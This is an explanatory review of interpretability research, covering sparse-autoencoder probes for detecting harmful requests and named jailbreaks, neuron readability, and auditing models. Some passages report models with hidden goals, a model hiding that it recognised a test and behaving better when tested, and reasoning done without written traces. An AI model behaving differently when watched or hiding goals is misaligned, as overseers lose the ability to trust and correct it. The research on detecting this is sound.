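### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team had invested heavily in SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests that used a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

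A dense linear probe, which uses all 3,584 numbers in an activation, can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as harmful examples being shorter. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to ignore such patterns and therefore do better on an out-of-distribution test.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The test data came from different collections and used different disguises. Some made harmful requests look acceptable, while others kept harmful-looking text but made the request harmless, for example by asking how many words the text contained.

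| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Two role-play prompts, the "AIM" prompt, a computer-generated string of characters | "Evil confidant" and "Pliny" prompts |
| Harmless tasks built around the text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe, applied to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution.

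A probe that used only the single best latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set. In their detailed results, the researchers reported that most of the improvement came at five latents or more, with a small gap remaining. The team had expected the dense probes to be the ones that did poorly out of distribution.

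To find out why the SAEs performed worse, the researchers trained another dense probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. This lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on new in-distribution examples, but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the out-of-distribution set. The SAE had discarded information that mattered more for the out-of-distribution examples.

The team also considered whether the comparison was unfair to SAEs. It had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, so they had never processed real chatbot replies and might lack latents for concepts specific to chat. The researchers trained some new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others by continuing to train existing SAEs on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Several refinements, including resetting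 some latents to make room for new concepts and adding the harmful requests to the SAE's training data, made no significant further difference.

The SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, and doubted that they would have noticed them using dense probes alone. The final scores don't reflect this contribution by the SAEs, because cleaning the data probably also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the same differences and done worse on the test.

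The baseline scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. The result is still informative because SAEs did worse than the baseline where the team had expected them to be strongest.

### What the DeepMind team withdrew

The researchers abandoned their prediction that probes on a few latents would generalize better. They also wrote that they no longer thought SAEs would be "a game-changer for interpretability". They guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and announced that their team would make basic SAE research a lower priority for now.

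They wanted future work on SAEs to focus on finding and fixing the method's flaws, and they named a recent variant, Matryoshka SAEs, as a good sign. They did not say that SAEs were useless or that others should stop working on them, and they said they might return to the subject. They did not withdraw any earlier paper or the SAEs they had released, but they concluded that their original way of training the chat versions had probably not been the best.

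The post is therefore a negative result followed by an update. The authors also corrected themselves, but only about a prediction, and they were unsure what its failure meant. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a small probe much. If it is such a combination, the SAEs may have learned the concepts poorly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also contain accidental patterns alongside the meaningful ones, which could lead a small probe to choose the wrong entries. The team guessed that several of these were true at once, and said that in hindsight it was no longer clear that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

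The harmful-intent result alone would not have changed the team's direction. The researchers gave more weight to how rarely anyone had found a convincing case of SAEs beating a good baseline. They argued that such cases should be easier to find if SAEs were the breakthrough people had hoped for.

### A favorable result that its authors reversed

One of the parallel projects they cited had begun with a favorable result. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had tested SAE probes during a two-week research sprint in a training program where Neel Nanda, the head of DeepMind's interpretability team, mentored them. In a forum post, they reported that probes on SAE latents were competitive with ordinary probes on about 60 datasets, and they claimed in the title that SAE probing was good for something.

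They then expanded the work into a paper and reached the opposite conclusion. They changed the post's title and added a notice at the top saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". They left the old findings below the notice, so anyone following an old link would see the correction first.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer from a model's activations. The questions included whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page and whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on a Llama model.

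Their main test imitated the choice facing someone who just wants the best classifier. This person trains five ordinary methods, including a linear probe and a small neural network, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and measures it on a separate test set. The person then repeats the process with SAE probes as extra candidates. If SAEs add anything, the second test score should usually be higher. The researchers called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method being an arrow. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

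With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were added as an option. An extra option can lower the test score when it beats the others on the validation set by luck.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help mainly when data were poor, rather than under such easy conditions, because a dictionary of meaningful concepts should then make up for missing information. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

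They also did worse than a linear probe on a new kind of data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, which a single latent did almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as DeepMind's. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE had found something closer to an English expression than to the concept of a living room, so the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", was misleading.

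The project also weakened a claim by another team, at Anthropic, which had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. That team's SAE probes used the highest value each latent reached across all the words in a text, whereas most ordinary probes use only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that also used every word, learning one direction to decide how much each word should count and another to read the answer. Against this baseline, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

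Anthropic's baseline also used the whole text, by taking the highest value of each of the model's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works badly, probably because a single raw activation seldom means anything by itself. They had no access to Anthropic's own dataset, so the original result may well hold there.

The authors report that several times an SAE gave an exciting result, but its advantage shrank or disappeared when they looked harder for a baseline. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Another latent revealed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space.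 Both problems were real, but the authors could also find them by examining the texts that an ordinary linear probe responded to most strongly.

SAEs kept some of their advantage. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabeled, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe trained on the faulty labels. SAEs were also more convenient, because a public website already offered descriptions of their latents. They may also show less prominent accidental patterns in a dataset, where a probe reveals only the most prominent one.

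The authors wrote on the forum, "We really wanted SAEs to win." They had also found "surprisingly few negative results" by others, and the paper names only two earlier ones. Perhaps few people had run the comparisons, or people whose SAEs lost to a baseline didn't think the result was worth writing up. If the latter was common, the published record made SAEs look better than their users found them to be. The authors did not want readers to overcorrect, and called their paper a single data point and not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

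The work appeared in the 2025 proceedings of ICML, a major peer-reviewed machine learning conference. In that abstract, Kantamneni and colleagues also write that they cannot rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks. The peer-reviewed version corrected the more optimistic informal version.

### Steering and unlearning

Besides detecting concepts, researchers can use a dictionary to steer a model, increasing a latent's activation to make the model talk about something. They can also hold a latent at a fixed value to suppress knowledge, which is a form of unlearning.

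In 2024, Eoin Farrell and two colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE latents, but baseline methods worked better. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench (2025) and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

SAEs steered poorly in AxBench partly because of how the latents were chosen. To steer toward a concept, a researcher first has to choose a latent, and the earlier work relied on descriptions written by a language model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead used labeled datasets to work out what each latent does, and SAEs chosen this way steered far better than AxBench had suggested. This corrects the earlier negative result, because some of the latents were better than their descriptions had indicated. SAEs were still not fully competitive with just asking for the concept in the prompt, however, and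 the new approach needs labeled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

The negative results are also less independent than they look. DeepMind's post presented the studies of probing, unlearning and steering as parallel work that strengthened its own finding. But Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the post and the probing paper, and Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, had worked on the unlearning paper. Shared authors don't make the measurements wrong, and these researchers had reasons to hope for positive results. Still, most of this evidence came from a group with the same research habits, and much of it used DeepMind's own SAEs, so it doesn't amount to four independent confirmations.

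### The case for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a probe only for something they already suspect, such as harmful intent, and they need examples of it. An SAE can show them something nobody had suspected, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data. Defenders of SAEs say that critics tested them on detection tasks even though they are tools for discovery.

One commenter on the probing study argued that even a perfect SAE, with every true concept in its dictionary and no reconstruction error, might lose to ordinary probes in this evaluation, though it would be enormously valuable for working out how a model computes things. The commenter also objected that the researchers had probed the same layer of the model for every task. If a concept were spread over many latents at that layer but contained in a single latent at another, probing that layer would weaken an SAE probe more than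 a dense probe, which can combine many weak signals. A reply partly conceded both points and described the results as mattering little to someone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but as bad news for anyone who had hoped for a more generally useful tool.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, made a different complaint in *rakuten sae probes for pii detection*, which deals with finding personal information in text. It said that recent evaluations had mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data, and so might underrate SAEs in real conditions. This fairly describes many benchmarks, but it fits the main negative results poorly. DeepMind tested on jailbreaks absent from the training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted their labels. The objection still has some merit, though, because random corruption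 is tidier than the mistakes real annotators make.

The best evidence for SAEs comes from auditing, in which investigators look for hidden or unwanted behavior in a model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked other teams to find out what it was, and SAEs helped. One of the researchers later wrote that a baseline, semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, had also worked well. The same researcher noted that deleting gendered words did well at removing gender bias from a classifier, a task that people had often cited as a success for SAEs.

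SAEs still remained in use. In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behavior in the company's models. Investigators there typically start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, look for the active latents that seem important, and use those latents to monitor other conversations. The researchers also described this process as cumbersome, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them related to grammar or specific word choices.

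Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce the clutter by averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages. They gave an open model's SAEs a conversation in which a chatbot wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned arithmetic and digits, while the top latent in the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the new latents the better description of a message 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out one message from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary latents often match specific words. Nobody had labeled these conversations for wrong answers in advance, so this is much closer to the use that defenders of SAEs have in mind. But the comparison was with another SAE, so it doesn't show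 how well a simple method would have done.

Other researchers are still trying to improve SAEs for control, as in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026). SAEs also have newer competitors for discovery. An SAE's dictionary must be interpreted before anyone can use it, as the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* points out, while older methods that put activations into words need labeled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which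 the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had earlier done much to lower expectations of SAEs but was evidently still interested in finding things in activations without labels.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team broadened its decision about SAEs into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would choose problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) turns out well, and would start with the simplest methods available. Every project would need a "proxy task", a measurable task that shows whether the work is progressing toward its real goal.

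Part of their reasoning was that they were disappointed with how far ambitious reverse-engineering had come, in their own work and other people's, and saw no sign that the reconstruction errors of SAEs and similar methods would go away. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and they write in the post that they made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress in reconstruction error and sparsity. They lowered the error, but they couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to go before an SAE became useful. They believe they would have learned much more, and sooner, from practical tasks. This corrects how they judged their work but doesn't dispute the error measurements.

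Other reasons would have applied even if SAEs had done better. Models had become capable enough to show behavior worth studying directly, such as scheming or recognizing that they were being tested. Researchers had also learned to train models with known hidden goals, so they could check their methods against a right answer. And the authors thought advanced AI might arrive within two to five years, which made slow research less attractive.

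An example from Anthropic brings the two kinds of reason together. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped unexpectedly to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in its activations associated with noticing a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did no better, although people had developed them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions than this. (Labeled data have kept their advantage over untrained methods too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a model's own neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples.)

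The DeepMind team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team advises building a dataset instead. The team says it gave SAEs a lower priority because the method did not seem useful enough to justify how much work the field was putting into it. It doesn't ask others to abandon reverse-engineering, which it calls one bet among several.

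Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar move a year later, but for different reasons. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new lines of basic research.

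Lindsey begins by saying that Anthropic increasingly needs the team's interpretability work to catch misaligned behavior during training and use, and to explain incidents such as its models' attacks on real computer systems. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers have more need to inspect activations directly.

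These reasons to want more from interpretability would support the change whether or not SAEs had met expectations. DeepMind's team tied its decision to specific tests that had gone badly and said which of its beliefs had changed. Lindsey's account of the growing demand leaves open whether Anthropic was wrong in 2023 to think that the main remaining obstacle was engineering.

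## Second looks at the evidence that single neurons are unreadable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that people could not make sense of a network's individual neurons. Part of the evidence came from one image-recognition network. In October 2026, one of the two people who found the best-known example said that they had misread it. Several 2026 studies of language models also found neurons more readable than most researchers had assumed, though critics doubt that this makes whole models much easier to understand.

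### A car feature among dog neurons

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total to produce a single number. A network would be easiest to understand if each neuron responded to one recognizable thing, such as a wheel.

Early interpretability researchers did much of their work on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. They could interpret many neurons in its early layers, such as those that responded to curves, but almost none in its last layer. One late neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that appears to respond to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

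Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a circuit (a group of connected neurons that carry out a computation together) that seemed to explain where such mixtures come from. One layer contained a neuron for cars, and in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread across several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. The researchers thought this saved space, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so the dog neurons could carry information about cars too, as long as later neurons could separate the two. This is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones.

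### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent cars, dogs and flowers. Each concept can have its own direction, a pattern of activation across the two neurons:

$$v_{\text{car}} = (1,\ 0) \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad v_{\text{flower}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A picture of a car and a dog produces the sum of the car and dog patterns. A later neuron tests for a car by multiplying the total pattern by the car direction and setting any negative result to zero.

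| In the picture | Car reading | Dog reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car, dog and flower | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one concept at a time, the readings are perfect. With two, they are correct but weaker, and with all three the patterns cancel out. In general, the reading for concept $j$, before negative values become zero, is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

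where $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$. The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It stays small if few concepts are present at once, or if their directions are nearly at right angles, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a very large number of such directions.

Someone who studied only the first neuron would see cars push it up and dogs and flowers push it down by equal amounts, and would find no sense in the mixture. There may be no sense to find, because rotating all three directions by the same angle would change the mixtures but leave the readings the same.

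*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. For example, a model can represent two concepts as directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition. The circuit in *Zoom In* was stronger evidence, because it seemed to take in a clean car signal and put out a mixture.

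If networks do overlap their concepts, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study anything else. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to do this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) justified the approach by saying that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In that work, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, used language models to write explanations of neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

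### Cammarata's new reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at Goodfire, wrote that he and Chris Olah had misunderstood the car circuit when they found it in 2019. If the dog neurons were storing a car, he argued, some later neuron would have to read the car back out of that combination, but "nothing reads that combination". He added that the car circuit was the only one of its kind that the researchers showed and the only one he ever saw, and that as far as he knew, nobody had published a second.

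Cammarata's alternative is that the "dog neurons" respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, rather than to dogs specifically (Gao, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese-language report on the essay). A car seen from the front fits that description. The neurons' signal then continues into both the circuits that identify cars and those that identify dogs. His team used automated agents to trace the connections and switch off parts of the circuit.

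The mistake came partly from feature visualization, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image to make a neuron respond more strongly. InceptionV1's training pictures included far more dogs than cars, and the algorithm tended to add dog features and keep them. The resulting images were full of fur and snouts even when a symmetrical front view alone would have activated the neuron.

To avoid this, the team kept the activation patterns of the artificial images close to those of real photographs. They also looked at the images that produced each neuron's most negative activations. On this evidence, the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and fireboat water jets activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

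The neuron's response to the fireboat makes the V-shape explanation more convincing, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect it. But people are good at finding a common property in pictures they have already seen, and a vague enough property will fit almost any set. A fairer test would fix the description first, then use it to predict the neuron's response to new images.

Cammarata calls the broader pattern "recursive generalization". As a network trains, a neuron starts responding to new things, each related to an earlier one but perhaps not to the others. One language-model neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition the grouping would be arbitrary, but here each step has a reason that researchers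 can look for by following the neuron through training.

### InceptionV1 retrained

Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's last layer was unreadable because design flaws overloaded the late layers, not because of superposition, and that weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

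He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons would instead combine unrelated things.

According to Gao, Cammarata ran a harsher test by cutting one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The network has no path around this layer, so all information had to pass through those 10 neurons. All 10 remained readable but covered more. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition only to the extent that the retrained network can still tell fine details apart, because details it has lost cannot overlap in its neurons.

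These experiments are the best evidence in the essay, because changing the architecture while holding size and data fixed isolates the architecture's effect. However, they used a small image classifier, and most of the interest is in language models.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have a single main job, though some of these also do minor, related jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

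The jump from 1.7% is smaller than it looks because the two figures come from different models and tools, and the old one counted whole neurons while the new one counts poles. If 10% of poles fail the test, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. A neuron with unrelated functions at its positive and negative poles also counts as two passes.

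Cammarata warns against taking the number too seriously. It depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, so a lower threshold counts more jobs for each neuron, though mostly related ones. The tools also make mistakes, and one found "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata removed the overall figure from a draft but restored it because early readers felt lost without one. He calls the estimates preliminary and the whole essay a "working hypothesis".

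### Three studies of language-model neurons

Three other studies from 2026 tested related claims in language models. None of them measured the 90% figure directly, and one is not independent of the essay.

Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one piece of behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…" and measured how strongly it preferred "like" to "likes". They scored each neuron's influence on that preference, kept the most influential ones, and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. They then calculated

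$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference in the full model ($M$), with only the chosen neurons working normally ($C$), and with none of them working normally ($\varnothing$). If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no working neurons and 3.8 with the chosen ones, faithfulness is 0.95.

A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, was nearly perfectly faithful. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because researchers measured each layer's output, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together, instead of the activations themselves. Measuring the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of scoring influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. This corrects an unfair comparison,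 much as stronger baselines corrected early results for SAE probes. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since each of the 200 neurons could still serve several unrelated functions elsewhere.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion to the essay, came closer to testing readability. Cammarata is one of its five authors. In a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they measured raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, seem to account for most of the model's predictive performance.

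The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model. Using the description, the judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a neuron for Colorado will seldom activate on random text, so even "American places" would be a useful description. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted word by word from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that their results don't imply that every neuron means one thing. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which is a more cautious conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

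The third study came from Anthropic, the company that had done most to popularize the alternative to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) considered what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The two topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

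By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure is a share of occasions, while Cammarata's 2–4% is a share of poles that nobody has explained yet, so the two aren't comparable. A neuron that activates for many unrelated reasons can still score well if its contribution makes sense each time.

Shone and Dunlap addressed two other reasons why researchers had given up on neurons. One was that a concept's representation seemed to change from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other was that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In a second article, they found that steering a model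 with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden.

### Objections

Researchers judging whether a neuron is readable have to decide what counts as one concept. "John" is one word but refers to many people. "Facing the camera" is one property, though a dictionary of concepts compiled before the experiment probably wouldn't have included it. A researcher who wants to find readable neurons can choose broader descriptions, and one who wants to find polysemantic neurons can split "cars" into sedans and trucks. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried to reduce it by grouping a neuron's activations according to which other neurons cause them and which are affected by them. Testing whether a description makes accurate predictions also helps, because a description broad enough to cover everything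 predicts very little.

The results also depend on the text that researchers give the model. The forum user testingthewaters makes this the main objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen, so a neuron's description should stay accurate on unusual inputs. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The user also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt does. The history of InceptionV1 gives the objection some support, since by Cammarata's account a surplus of dog pictures had misled researchers for years.

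*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether Goodfire's 92.2% figure holds for other models. It covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measures how many neurons in each had to stay active on each word to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of conventional models tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

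This is far more than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed. Their test concerned one choice between two verb forms, and it held the other neurons at their average values, which preserved whatever the test sentences had in common. A small circuit can explain a narrow choice, but a model uses vastly more neurons to predict ordinary text, and that number grows with the size of the model even if every neuron is readable.

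Goodfire's model also has an unusual structure that affects the count. Most of its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each word. Another expert is always on. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched and counted only the neurons in the selected experts, keeping about 7.8% of them. According to inneratom-ai, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the always-on expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. The conclusion that most activations matter little holds either way.

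The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since it controls which words reach them. In two other models of this type, grouping words with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model. It plans to test the 90% claim next.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a peer-reviewed study of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, found that explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components. This contrasts with Cammarata's results. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute the finding to its architecture. Still, the finding shows that "already clean" is not true of neural networks in general.

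Even if neurons are readable, superposition could still happen elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects a similar kind of compression in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. The need for compression is much greater there. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors argues that overlapping concepts everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably more than cancel the savings. Researchers often apply SAEs to the residual stream, so Cammarata's case against untangling the neurons mostly doesn't apply to that use. Cammarata also criticizes SAEs themselves. According to Gao, the SAE latents in Cammarata's experiments responded to a range of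 inputs several times broader than the original neurons did.

Others object to the essay's optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to a news report by newsroomamerica.com (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work internally. "Hunch" is a fair word for the essay's forecast for the field but too weak a word for the retraining experiments. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know what every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons combine to produce a lie or a plan.

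### Going back to the original circuit

When SAE probes lost to linear probes, researchers could not tell from the benchmark scores whether they had trained poor SAEs or had been wrong about the reason for needing SAEs. Cammarata examined that reason. The old network is still available, so anyone who doubts the new reading can trace the same connections and look for a later neuron that recovers the car feature.

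Finding no such neuron would remove the example without disproving the superposition hypothesis. The hypothesis also has support from small artificial networks, in which researchers can create superposition deliberately. The car circuit was important because it seemed to show superposition in a network that nobody had designed to produce it.

Cammarata's essay appeared more than six and a half years after *Zoom In*, and most of the research on SAEs dates from the years between. Some of the delay was hard to avoid, because the new reading relied on better visualizations, newer architectures and automated agents that could run many experiments. But the idea of recursive generalization had already appeared in 2021, in a subsection of another paper that Cammarata co-wrote and that he now describes as forgotten. The lack of a second example was also a warning, but it was easy to miss because a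 researcher who looks for another such circuit and doesn't find one has little to publish. Cammarata, one of the six authors of *Zoom In*, changed his interpretation of the circuit but did not dispute that the car neuron connects to the neurons he and Olah had labeled as dogs.

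## Authors' own accounts of overstated or failed work

Cammarata reinterpreted the car circuit more than six years after he helped describe it, with much better tools. Authors can also revise a claim within months and without new tools. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, said it had oversold one of its own projects. Alex Turner has spent several years attaching warnings to theorems he still considers correct. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that a research program had mostly failed, although it had published very little about it.

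### Redwood's injury filter

An AI system that behaves well in every ordinary test may still do something disastrous in a situation too rare to have come up. Developers can use adversarial training to reduce this risk. They search for inputs that make the model fail, add them to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. Redwood wanted to continue this process until, as far as anyone could tell, the system never failed.

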